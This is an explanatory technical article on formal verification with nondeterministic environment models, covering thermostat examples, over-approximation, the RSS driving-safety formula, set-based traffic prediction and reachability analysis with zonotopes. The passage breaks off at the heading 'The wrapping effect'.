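# Modelling the environment as a nondeterministic disturbance in formal verification

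## What a proof against an unpredictable environment says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, such as a program, a computer chip or a machine's controller, meets a precisely stated requirement. Testing examines some of the situations the system could meet, whereas a proof covers every situation in a mathematical model, so its value depends on what the modeller included. Much of the difficulty comes from things outside the system that act on it, such as weather, electrical noise, road users and human operators, which engineers rarely know enough to predict. A common approach is to let the modelled environment do anything within stated limits and require the proof to hold in every case.

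### System, environment and property

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe the usual procedure in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. A verification tool takes a model of the system, S, a model of the environment, E, and the property to prove, Φ. The environment is everything outside the system that can affect it. The tool checks whether S satisfies Φ in E and outputs yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates Φ.

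Take a thermostat in a living room. S is the thermostat together with its heater. E is whatever draws heat out of the room, which depends on the wind, the walls and who leaves the door open. Suppose nobody has a model of all that, but the owner is confident that the room always loses between 0.1 and 0.3 degrees a minute. Φ is the requirement that the room stays between 19 and 21 °C. The thermostat takes a reading once a minute. It switches the heater on below 19.5 °C, off above 20.5 °C, and otherwise leaves it as it was. The heater adds 0.5 degrees a minute, so the temperature T follows the rule

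T(k+1) = T(k) + 0.5·u(k) − w(k), with 0.1 ≤ w(k) ≤ 0.3,

where k counts minutes and u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The heat loss w is a disturbance: an input that the environment chooses, treated as if an adversary picked it. The interval from 0.1 to 0.3 is the disturbance set.

The proof assumes the room starts between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. If the heater is off during a minute, the last reading was at least 19.5 °C, and the room can lose at most 0.3 °C, so it ends the minute at 19.2 °C or above. If the heater is on, the last reading was at most 20.5 °C, and the room can gain at most 0.4 °C, so it ends the minute at 20.9 °C or below. The room always warms with the heater on and cools with it off, so it can't fall below 19.2 °C while the heater is on or rise above 20.9 °C while it is off. The temperature therefore stays between 19.2 and 20.9 °C forever, whatever sequence of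 heat losses occurs and whatever causes them.

*Formally Verified Self-adaptation of an Incubator Digital Twin* (Wright, Gomes and Woodcock, 2022) models a laboratory system similar to this room, a styrofoam box with a heater and a fan inside. Two linked equations describe the temperatures of the heater and the air, and one of their coefficients sets how fast the box loses heat. Opening the lid raises that coefficient about tenfold. Wright and colleagues use intervals for the quantities they don't know exactly. Each interval represents a fixed but unknown number, so there is less uncertainty than in the living room, where the heat loss may change every minute. Their software can also let a parameter vary during the run, but the range of possible behaviour then grows much larger.

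### Free choice, chance and a single run

An environment model is nondeterministic when the environment can take any of the listed options and none of them is assigned a probability. Two other ways of modelling the environment are more familiar, but they are used to answer different questions.

One option is to simulate the system. With the loss fixed at 0.2 degrees every minute, running the equation forward produces a single saw-toothed temperature curve. If the curve stays within limits, that run was safe, but it doesn't show that the system would be safe on a windy night. Wright and colleagues likewise object that standard numerical simulation approximates one trajectory and cannot represent uncertainty. They instead compute an enclosure that contains every trajectory the intervals permit.

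The other is to attach probabilities to the losses and ask how likely the room is to get too cold. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains how chance and nondeterminism combine, using a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Most of each turn is decided by the chance roll of a die, but when the die shows a basket, the player may take any fruit, which is a nondeterministic choice. A model with both is a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that settles all the free choices, and a typical query is whether a bound on a probability holds for every policy, or for at least one.

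A safety proof against an unpredictable environment must cover every possible disturbance. Computer scientists call this the demonic reading of nondeterminism. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) illustrates it with an adversary who tries to guess a fair coin. An adversary who guesses before the toss is right with probability exactly one half, but one who chooses after seeing the result can match it every time, or never. In a proof that covers all disturbances, the environment can also choose late, so the worst draught may arrive in the minute after the heater goes off.

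Nondeterminism does not always represent the environment. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) uses probability for uncertainty about the surroundings and nondeterminism for the decisions open to the agent, which is almost the reverse of the thermostat example. In *Module Checking Revisited*, Kupferman and Vardi distinguish internal choices, which the system resolves, from external choices, which the environment resolves. The choices discussed here are external.

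Leaving out probabilities helps because the owner of the room needs to know only how bad the draughts can get, not how often they come. But it also means that a draught that blows once in a century counts as much as one that blows daily.

### Including more than can happen

The owner's interval probably allows sequences of losses that no real room would show, such as a jump from 0.1 to 0.3 and back every other minute for a year. Such a model is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every real behaviour and possibly some unreal ones. The unreal ones don't invalidate a successful proof. Suppose the set R of real behaviours is contained in the set M of behaviours in the model. If no member of M violates Φ, then no member of R does either.

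For systems with a finite number of states, we can check the inclusion step by step using a simulation relation, which is unrelated to computer simulation. *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* (Grumberg, 2022) gives the standard definition. A coarse model simulates a detailed one if their starting states correspond, corresponding states agree on the facts that Φ mentions, and every step the detailed model can take has a matching step in the coarse one. Every run of the detailed model then has a counterpart in the coarse model, so properties that hold on all runs of the coarse model also hold on all runs of the detailed one.

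That relation connects one model with another, but no theorem can establish that a model matches the physical world. A method is sound if its "safe" verdict is always true of the model it was given, so a sound method can certify a controller using a model that matches no real room. Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues, in *Safe Temperature Regulation*, show what can happen when the model is wrong. They used a theorem prover to prove a temperature controller safe for any box whose physical constants meet certain conditions, then ran it on a real heated box whose air temperature had to stay between 36.5 and 37.75 °C. The temperature stayed within these limits with two sets of constants fitted to measurements from the box. It also stayed within them when they nearly doubled the constant for the heat capacity of the air, which the controller's switching limits do not use. When they made the heat-loss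 coefficient 50% too large, the real temperature left the limits. The proof was correct, but it applied to a box that loses heat faster than the real one.

### Why a failed proof may mean nothing

The argument from M to R does not run backwards. If some member of M violates Φ, that member may lie outside R.

A cautious owner might raise the upper limit on the heat loss from 0.3 to 0.6 degrees a minute, to allow for an open window. The room can then be at 19.5 °C with the heater off, lose 0.6 degrees in a minute and fall to 18.9 °C, below the minimum allowed temperature. The heater adds only 0.5 degrees a minute, so it may never warm the room back up. This hazard is real if the window can open. If the window is sealed shut, the failure cannot occur, and the verification tool's report of it is called a spurious counterexample.

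Spurious counterexamples also arise when a modeller merges states to save work. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, gives the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, with green and yellow merged into "go". The real light passes from green to yellow, so the merged model needs a step from "go" to "go", which it can repeat forever. The model therefore violates the property that the light always turns red again, even though the real light satisfies it. The counterexample is an endless "go", which the real light cannot produce.

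### Which properties carry over

A property proved for the model also holds for the real system if it concerns all behaviours. The clearest example is a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens. *Probabilistic Program Abstractions* (2017) formalises this as a set of bad states that the program never reaches. The thermostat's Φ has the same form, with every temperature outside 19 to 21 °C counting as bad.

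As Grumberg points out, claims that something good eventually happens on every run also transfer, provided they are true of the model. Adding a few behaviours to the model can easily make them false, as the traffic light shows. In the living room example, if losses are at most 0.3 degrees a minute, a cold room gains at least 0.2 degrees a minute and must warm up. But if the model also allows a steady loss of 0.5 degrees a minute, the room can stay cold indefinitely with the heater running.

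Claims that something good *can* happen do not transfer from the model to the real system, because the good behaviour may exist only in the model. In the living-room model, the temperature can reach 20.9 °C if the reading is exactly 20.5 with the heater on and the room loses only 0.1 degrees over the next minute. If the real loss per minute is never below 0.2 degrees, the real room never gets above 20.8.

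Kupferman and Vardi give the example of a machine that serves ham or cheese sandwiches to a line of customers. In the most permissive environment, where customers may ask for either, the machine can always eventually serve ham, but it cannot if nobody in the line likes ham. Requirements on all behaviours therefore need checking only against the most permissive environment, while a requirement about what can happen must hold however customers restrict their choices. The second check is much harder. For CTL, a widely used logic that can express both kinds of requirement, the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the requirement.

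### Proved, refuted or inconclusive

A verification run can lead to three conclusions about the real system. Safety is proved if the tool returns "yes" and the model contains every real behaviour. It is refuted if the real system and environment can produce a counterexample. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. This includes cases where nobody has yet confirmed or dismissed the counterexample, and cases where the calculation ran out of time or memory. A "no" from an over-approximate model is inconclusive until someone checks the counterexample, though people often read it as a refutation.

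Some methods allow a third answer, "indefinite", alongside true and false. Grumberg describes models with "may" steps, which include everything the real system might do, and "must" steps, which include only what it can certainly do. If a property is true or false on such a model, it has the same value on the real system's full model. If the may and must steps don't settle the property, the answer is "indefinite".

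The incubator software of Wright and colleagues likewise returns True, Unknown or False, with Unknown meaning that the enclosure of possible temperatures is too wide to decide. False means that the property fails for every permitted starting state and parameter value, not just for some. In one simulated experiment, the lid came off and the controller drove the heater above 70 °C to compensate. Once the lid was back on, the check returned False for the requirement that the air stay at or below 60 °C over the next 1,000 seconds, so in the model no choice of parameters would have avoided overheating.

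### What leaving out detail buys, and what it costs

A coarse environment model makes the analysis more tractable, meaning more likely to finish with the time and memory available, but also more conservative, meaning that it fails to certify more systems that are in fact safe. A coarse model also takes much less work to write. Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2022) note in *Pareto-Rational Verification* that a faithful and sufficiently precise model may be impossible to write when the environment includes human drivers. Stating limits on what the drivers can do requires much less knowledge.

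A model that allows more behaviours often has fewer states, so checking it takes less computation. The merged traffic light, for example, has two states instead of three, even though it can do things the real one cannot. This saving matters because the number of states multiplies as detail is added. The orchard game of Volk and colleagues has 90 states with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each, and about 22,500 in the full version with four of each. Industrial designs are far larger. Clarke and colleagues had a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables that their existing tools could not handle. Their own program automatically abstracted 144 of the variables, restored detail in three rounds, and then found a subtle error.

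According to Seshia and colleagues, this approach has traditionally succeeded with device drivers and the protocols that keep processor memories consistent, but they doubt that it extends to AI systems in open surroundings. In those older applications, the environment can reach the system only through a well-defined interface, so the assumed limits on the environment's behaviour can be both true and tight enough to be useful.

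In the heated box of Isasa and colleagues, the controller may switch the heater on only when the heater is cooler than one threshold, and off only when it is hotter than another. With the fitted heat-loss coefficient, these thresholds are 49.47 and 49.17 °C, so at least one action is always allowed. With the coefficient 50% larger, they are 55.92 and 55.24 °C. A proof covering both values and everything between would require the controller to respect the stricter threshold in each direction. It could heat only below 49.47 °C and switch off only above 55.24 °C, leaving it no permitted action for almost six degrees in between, so the proof would fail for this design. A controller that also used the measured air temperature might succeed, and the box might be safe at any one coefficient in the range.

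## Deciding what the environment is allowed to do

The thermostat's disturbance set, 0.1 to 0.3 degrees a minute, came from the owner's confidence about one living room. For a less familiar environment, engineers usually start by listing the interface variables, the quantities through which the environment can affect the system. They then decide which of these the environment may choose during a run, treat those as disturbances, and set limits on them. The proof fails if the limits are too loose. Limits that are too tight exclude some real behaviour, and if they exclude all behaviour, the proof succeeds but shows nothing about how the system behaves. Listing the variables is quick for the living room, which has only one. Road traffic is much harder to model, and researchers disagree about how much freedom a model should give to other drivers.

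### Listing what can reach the system

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes software for an automated car that predicts where other road users could be over the next few seconds. The software needs each road user's type (such as pedestrian, bicycle, car or truck), position, speed, heading and size. It also needs a map of the lanes, who has right of way, and the car's field of view, meaning the area in which the sensors are certain to detect everyone present at the start.

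Only the acceleration, braking and steering of other road users are disturbances, because the environment chooses them from moment to moment. The software takes the map as given. Initial positions, speeds and headings are measured with bounded error, so they enter the model as intervals. A truck's length is uncertain but doesn't change.

The environment model should also include road users whom the sensors cannot see. Koschi and Althoff place a "phantom" road user wherever a lane or path crosses the edge of the field of view and could lead into the car's way. A moving phantom may have any speed the model permits there. At a simulated city intersection, where the sensors reached 33 metres and three road users blocked the view, the software added three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles.

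Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can complete such a list. They argue that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter, let alone all the ways those variables could behave. A car lacks the well-defined interface of a device driver. Its sensors register only part of the scene, with errors, and much of what they miss can still affect the car. A missing variable is a worse problem than a badly chosen limit. If the list omits a mattress falling off a lorry, widening the limits on the listed variables will not add it to the model.

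### Why other drivers need limits

If a modeller lets the other cars do anything, they can always cause a crash, whatever the automated car does. Seshia and colleagues expect nondeterministic models of traffic to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, illustrate the difficulty in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* with a car that has others ahead, behind and on both sides. Nothing the car does can guarantee that none of them will hit it. They remark that a car forbidden to enter such positions would have to stay in the parking lot, since any highway with more than two lanes will produce them.

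Many of these counterexamples are genuine, because a driver could swerve into the car. They show that no car can meet the requirement "never be in a collision" on a shared road. A modeller who wants a proof must therefore limit what other drivers do in the model, or weaken the requirement to something like "never cause a collision". The methods described below do both.

### Kinds of constraint

The simplest constraint is a fixed range. By default, Koschi and Althoff assume that a motor vehicle accelerates at no more than 8 m/s² in any direction, a cyclist at no more than 3.5 and a pedestrian at no more than 1. If a is the limit, after t seconds a road user is within ½·a·t² of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. After one second, a car initially travelling at 20 m/s is therefore within 4 metres of a point 20 metres ahead of where it started. After three seconds, it is within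 36 metres of a point 60 metres ahead.

A fixed range lets the disturbance jump from one end to the other in an instant. A limit on its rate of change prevents this. In the living room, the owner might add that the heat loss changes by at most 0.02 degrees a minute from one minute to the next. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 then takes at least ten minutes, so the model no longer includes the unrealistic case where the loss jumps back and forth every other minute. However, the model has to keep track of the previous loss, which adds a variable to the state. The limit on a car's acceleration works in the same way if the car's speed is treated as the disturbance.

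Other quantities are unknown but constant, like the coefficients of the laboratory incubator. Koschi and Althoff treat the dimensions of other vehicles this way. A car moving forwards cannot reach the area inside its tightest turning circle, whose size depends on the distance between the car's axles. Since this distance is known only to within a range, the software rules out only the area that lies inside the circle for every value in the range. Poor measurements can shrink that area to nothing, in which case the constraint has no effect but does not invalidate the proof.

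Some ranges depend on the state. An engine of limited power accelerates a fast car less than a slow one, so Koschi and Althoff reduce the limit on forward acceleration, which is 8 m/s² at low speeds, in inverse proportion to speed above 7 m/s. The limit is 4 m/s² at 14 m/s and 2.8 m/s² at 20 m/s. They leave the braking limit unchanged. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, note that a modeller who cannot estimate the engine's power may drop this constraint on forward acceleration. Dropping it enlarges the predicted area but keeps the proof valid.

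Rules about the order of events need a different notation. One option is an automaton, a list of states and permitted steps between them, such as a traffic light that must go from green to yellow before red. Another is temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a temporal-logic formula to describe a no-passing sign and the rule that cars stay on the road. It then computes a set that contains every legal behaviour of another car. A cruder method finds every position the car could reach and deletes the illegal ones, but this can keep legal positions that the car could reach only by overtaking illegally first.

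One can also constrain the environment by its goals. Bruyère and colleagues describe three cars at an intersection, each with its own traffic light. Car 1 drives itself and crosses when its light is green and no accident is in the way. The environment is the other two cars and the system that controls the lights. The cars crash if lights 1 and 2, or lights 2 and 3, turn green together. If the environment is unconstrained, the proof fails immediately, because the light controller can cause a crash or leave light 1 red forever.

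Bruyère and colleagues instead give the environment four goals: no car waits forever, car 2 crosses safely before car 3, car 3 crosses safely before car 2, and more than one car crosses at the same time. The second and third goals conflict, so no run achieves all four. The verification considers only Pareto-optimal runs, meaning that no other run achieves the same goals and at least one more. A run can be Pareto-optimal in two ways. The controller can turn lights 1 and 3 green together and light 2 afterwards, which achieves every goal except car 2 crossing before car 3. Or it can turn the lights green one at a time, with 2 before 3, which achieves the first two goals. Car 1 crosses safely in both cases, so the proof succeeds.

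For requirements in linear temporal logic, a standard language for properties of single runs, this problem is in the same complexity class as ordinary model checking. The weakness of the approach is that it assumes everything in the environment behaves optimally for some sensible list of goals. The model therefore leaves out a faulty light controller or a driver who misjudges a gap.

### Working backwards from the proof

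All these constraints start from what the modeller believes about the environment. Seshia and colleagues suggest starting from the system instead. They would look for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient to prove the requirement, ideally the weakest that are. The system should also be able to monitor these assumptions efficiently while it runs.

The thermostat is simple enough to do this by hand. With the heater off, the room starts each minute at 19.5 °C or above, so it stays at or above 19 °C if it loses at most 0.5 degrees. With the heater on, it starts at 20.5 °C or below, so it stays at or below 21 °C if the loss is never negative. Outside the band from 19.5 to 20.5 °C, the same limits ensure the room gets no colder while the heater is on and no warmer while it is off. The thermostat therefore keeps the room within its limits as long as the loss is between 0 and 0.5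 degrees a minute. Any wider interval would allow a violation within one minute from some permitted starting state. An owner who is unsure that the loss stays between 0.1 and 0.3 degrees may well be sure of this wider range.

Seshia and colleagues have extracted assumptions of this kind for simple traffic cases, and they call the results preliminary. The method also can't add a variable that nobody listed.

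### A reasonable worst case

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their limits on the environment on tort law, which imposes a duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could hurt others. Drivers prepare for a reasonable worst case, because they could not drive at all if they had to prepare for the most extreme one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues formalize one interpretation of this duty in a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that follows RSS should never cause an accident, and should be careful enough to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

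The model formalises five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not take the right of way when others fail to give it. It must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

The first rule leads to a formula for following distance. Suppose a rear car at speed v_r follows a front car at speed v_f. The front car may brake at up to b_f. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes. During that time it may still accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_r or harder until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

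d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the next gives its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last subtracts the braking distance of the front car.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the formula assumes the front car brakes harder than the rear car. Once the front car is slower, it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

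Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, during which it accelerates at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the gap would have to be 81.5 metres. If instead the rear car could guarantee braking of 6 m/s², with the same limit on the front car, about 36 metres would be enough.

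The formula covers one episode of braking, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues specify a "proper response" to cover a whole journey. While the gap is safe, the rear car may drive freely. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car has ρ seconds in which it may accelerate at no more than a, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still unsafe, it must not set off. Each episode begins when the gap is just large enough, so the formula rules out a collision in every episode.

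When several cars are nearby, the software works out the proper response to each separately and obeys the strictest limit on acceleration. This works because the rules never require opposite actions. If they also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the first car could have to accelerate and brake at once.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. It leaves the cars' control choices nondeterministic and proves that no collisions occur in the direction of travel.

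All of this depends on the value of b_f, and the rear car has no way to determine how hard the front car can brake. Suppose the rear car keeps the 56.5 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², which is possible with good tyres on a dry road. The front car stops in 20 metres, so the rear car has 76.5 metres to stop. In the worst case it needs 81.5 metres, and the cars collide. If it merely holds its speed during the response time, it needs only 70. A false assumption therefore removes the guarantee but does not make a crash certain, because other pessimistic assumptions leave some margin.

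A very large b_f would cover more real behaviour but make driving extremely defensive. With an infinite value, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, which could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry and icy roads.

### Predicting every place a road user could be

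RSS specifies how the automated car must respond in particular situations. Althoff and several co-authors developed a more general method, set-based prediction, which computes the whole area that each other road user could occupy during successive short intervals of time. The software compares these areas with the area that the automated car plans to occupy in each interval. If the car's area never overlaps any of the others, the car can't collide with anyone who keeps to the assumed limits.

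Koschi and Althoff give each limit a physical or a legal basis. Their default settings include the following.

| Limit on other road users | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and braking | Motor vehicles 8 m/s², cyclists 3.5, pedestrians 1 | Physics |
| Speed of pedestrians and cyclists | 2 m/s and 12 m/s | Physics and a technical standard |
| Speed of motor vehicles | 1.2 times the posted limit | Traffic rules |
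| Direction | Vehicles do not reverse | Traffic rules |
| Lanes | Vehicles change lanes, but not into oncoming traffic | Traffic rules |
| Right of way | Nobody enters an area where others have priority | Traffic rules |
| Distance | Nobody merges too closely in front of the automated car | Traffic rules |

What a proof covers depends on whether the model's constraints are physical or legal. If a physical limit has the right value, no real driver can exceed it, so the model still contains every real behaviour. Drivers can break a legal limit, so a model that includes one over-approximates only the traffic that obeys that rule. Althoff and Magdici point out that a user can remove any of the constraints and the method stays sound, though the automated car will then drive more conservatively.

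The predicted areas grow quickly with time, as the 36-metre circle after three seconds suggests. Althoff and Magdici therefore verify only the first part of a planned manoeuvre, followed by a fail-safe that brings the car to a standstill or to a safe distance behind another vehicle. The longer plan, such as overtaking, can use ordinary predictions of what other drivers are likely to do. While the car drives, the software keeps trying to verify the next part. If verification fails, the car continues with the last verified plan and carries out the fail-safe if necessary.

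To find out whether this leaves enough room to drive, Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction in a BMW on four drives along a 17-kilometre route near Munich in March 2019. They computed the car's own trajectories afterwards, because the authorities had not yet approved driving with them. With a horizon of three seconds, they found collision-free trajectories in all but a few situations, where the software had no information about right of way and so could not assume that others would yield. The result suggests that the prediction is not too conservative, though the car never followed the trajectories in traffic.

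Newer work replaces the computed areas with learned ones. *FloCOS* (2026) trains a model to predict compact areas that surrounding vehicles might occupy. As with set-based prediction, avoiding these areas rules out a collision as long as they contain the vehicles' true positions at every predicted step. Training does not guarantee this, so the paper measures how often the areas contain the true positions and reports the size of the areas separately.

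### The freezing robot problem

Even with legal limits, the predicted areas can cover every way forward. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem. In a dense crowd, a robot that allows for everything each person might do finds no safe path, so it stops or makes needless evasive movements. The usual explanation is that the robot models people as moving independently of it, when people actually make room for one another and for robots.

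*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) shows the trade-off in an experiment with a wheeled robot that patrolled between three points while people walked across its route. One planner required the robot to stay indefinitely within a region that it could guarantee to be safe. The robot often slowed down or stopped, and it took the longest in both scenarios, at 157.6 and 264.3 seconds. A planner that did not predict people's movements was the fastest but collided in both scenarios. Another planner based on reachable sets moved fluently, so reachability-based planners do not always cause such stopping.

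Cars have a similar problem with areas they cannot see. According to *Don't double it* (2026), early methods assumed that an infinitely long vehicle might emerge at full speed from any hidden area. Such caution can cause deadlocks in dense traffic. It can also be dangerous, because other drivers struggle to predict a car that brakes for no visible reason.

One remedy is to assume some cooperation. Koschi and Althoff's model forbids passing vehicles on multi-lane roads to merge directly in front of the automated car, which leaves it enough free space. This rule excludes real behaviour, since drivers do sometimes cut in. In *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, Koschi and Althoff also account for how road users affect each other. For example, a car cannot drive through a stationary vehicle, so it may be unable to reach the space beyond. This restriction is physical and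 excludes no real behaviour.

### A standard for the assumptions

If every manufacturer decided for itself what counts as reasonable conduct, proofs for different cars would be hard to compare. IEEE 2846, which IEEE (2022) issued in April 2022 and lists as active, is an attempt to set a common baseline. For a set of driving scenarios, it defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers of safety models must take into account.

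The standard is limited in scope. IEEE's working group page (*WG*) says that it excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) says that the standard covers only assumptions about motion and leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) follows the standard's method to express assumptions as bounds on motion, and derives the values of those bounds from recorded traffic.

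*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard also has no procedure for checking that a vehicle conforms, does not prescribe how the automated vehicle should behave, and does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe with each other. RSS, by contrast, was intended to provably prevent accidents if everyone followed the rules.

IEEE (2026) reported in May that an approved draft of an amendment to the standard, 2846a, was on sale, with formal publication due that summer. The amendment adds scenarios and kinds of road user. A companion document, IEEE 3321, appeared in April 2025 and explains how to apply the standard, including how to find and validate values for the assumptions. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber.

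### The crashes that reasonable conduct leaves out

Many crashes happen because somebody behaves unreasonably, such as a driver who runs a red light, strays into oncoming traffic or reverses without looking. A model that assumes reasonable conduct excludes such behaviour, so a proof in it does not cover some of the events that people most want a safe car to survive.

Koschi and Althoff anticipate the objection and reply that their limits come from applicable law. They argue that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, and say that most probabilistic methods offer none. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts the premise behind this reply. It agrees with Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that a car cannot avoid every situation in which others could hit it, and considers it pointless to try.

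These methods also account for people who misbehave. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a software tool for set-based prediction, drops an assumption for an individual road user as soon as it detects that they have violated it, which enlarges the area that the automated car must avoid. RSS has a rule about avoiding accidents, which Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page illustrates with an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must swerve into the next lane if it can do so without causing a different collision, even if that breaks a rule about lane lines.

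These measures reduce the harm from a broken assumption, but they don't restore the proof. Dropping an assumption helps only once the violation is visible, when there may be no safe manoeuvre left. Similarly, a vehicle can be required to try to swerve, but there is no guarantee that a way out exists.

The Munich drives give some idea of how often road users break the model's limits. Motor vehicles exceeded the acceleration limit in 0.03% of detections and the speed limit, with its 20% allowance, in 0.21%. Pedestrians exceeded their acceleration limit in 6.91% and their speed limit in 5.83%. In 31.07% of detections, cyclists were outside the lanes the model allowed them. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations to measurement errors and gaps in the map, but report that some were real.

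The reply is weakest for pedestrians. No choice of limits can protect a car that has others on every side, but a modeller does not have to assume that pedestrians never exceed 2 m/s, which is a brisk walk and slower than a running child. Under the default limits, a person standing still can move at most 4 metres in three seconds. If the model allowed acceleration of 3 m/s² and a speed of 6 m/s, the distance would be 12 metres, and a car on a city street would have to be ready for anyone on the pavement within that range to run in front of it.

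## Computing every state the system can reach

For the thermostat, checking one minute was enough because the same argument held for every minute. For most systems, a verification tool has to track the possible states over many steps. It computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system can enter under some allowed disturbance, and checks whether any of those states is bad. The circle around a car derived from Koschi and Althoff's acceleration limit, with a radius of 36 metres after three seconds, is the reachable set of a very simple model.

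### One step at a time

Suppose the model is x(k+1) = f(x(k), w(k)), where x is the state, k counts steps, and the environment picks each w(k) from the disturbance set W. Let R(k) be the set of states possible after k steps. R(0) contains the permitted starting states, and each later set follows from the one before:

R(k+1) = { f(x, w) : x in R(k) and w in W }.

The system is safe for N steps if none of the sets R(0) to R(N) contains a bad state. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) gives the corresponding definition for systems that move continuously. For those systems, the tool must also cover the times between steps, or it could miss a modelled car passing through a wall between two checks.

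Take a state that halves at every step and then receives a push from the environment:

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k), with x(0) = 0 and −b ≤ w(k) ≤ b.

The requirement is that x stays between −3 and 3. After one step, x can be anywhere from −b to b. Its maximum distance from 0 is 1.5b after two steps, 1.75b after three, and 2b·(1 − 1/2ᵏ) after k. This maximum approaches 2b but never reaches it, so the requirement holds forever exactly when b is at most 1.5.

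No tool can compute infinitely many steps, but that isn't necessary here. From any state between −2b and 2b, the next state is at most 0.5·2b + b = 2b from zero, so it lies in the same interval. A set is called invariant if no allowed disturbance can push the state out of it. Finding an invariant set that contains all the starting states and no bad ones proves that the system is safe for all time.

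With b = 2 the proof fails, because three pushes of +2 in a row take x to 2, then 3, then 3.5. But if the real disturbance always alternates between +2 and −2, x goes to 2, −1, 1.5, −1.25, before settling into a swing between about 1.33 and −1.33. It then never gets further than 2 from zero, so the failed proof is a false alarm.

No other choice of b would help, since the interval has to extend to 2 to include the real disturbance but stop at 1.5 for the proof to succeed. The two requirements conflict because an interval cannot express that each push has the opposite sign to the last. To use that fact, the model would need an extra state variable to store the previous sign.

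### Storing a set in a computer

In one dimension, two numbers describe each of these sets. With more variables, the tool needs a way to store each set's shape. The simplest way is to use a box, which gives each variable its own range.

If the model is linear, the tool computes each step by multiplying every state in the set by a matrix, which may stretch, turn or skew the set, and then adding every allowed disturbance to each resulting state. The sum of two boxes aligned with the axes is another such box, but a turned box generally no longer lines up with the axes, so the tool has to enclose it in a larger one that does.

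Zonotopes avoid this problem. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, define a zonotope by a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₕ, known as generators. It contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₕgₕ, with each β between −1 and 1.

A square with sides of length 2 centred on the origin has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding a third generator, (1, 1), turns it into a hexagon. The tool can multiply a zonotope by a matrix and add two zonotopes exactly. For the first operation, it multiplies the centre and each generator by the matrix. For the second, it adds the two centres and joins the lists of generators.

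The lists of generators grow, however. If the disturbance has two generators, each step adds two to the zonotope, which makes 200 after 100 steps. The tool has to multiply all the zonotope's generators at each step, so the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. Most tools therefore replace the zonotope from time to time with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. A common method keeps some of the generators and encloses the rest in a box.

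Nonlinear models cause a further difficulty because they can bend a set, for example into a banana shape. Boxes and zonotopes fit such a set badly because they are convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. A Taylor model fits it better because it combines a polynomial, which can follow the curve, with an interval that covers the polynomial's error. According to Althoff and colleagues, tools commonly guess this interval, test whether it encloses every solution, and enlarge it if the test fails.

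Alternatively, the tool can keep zonotopes, replace the nonlinear model at each step with a linear one, and enlarge the set to cover the resulting error. A linear model approximates a nonlinear one well only over a small region, so a larger set produces a larger error, which enlarges the set again. In some of the nonlinear problems on which Krsmanović and colleagues tested established methods, the set grew so fast that the analysis failed.

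### The wrapping effect

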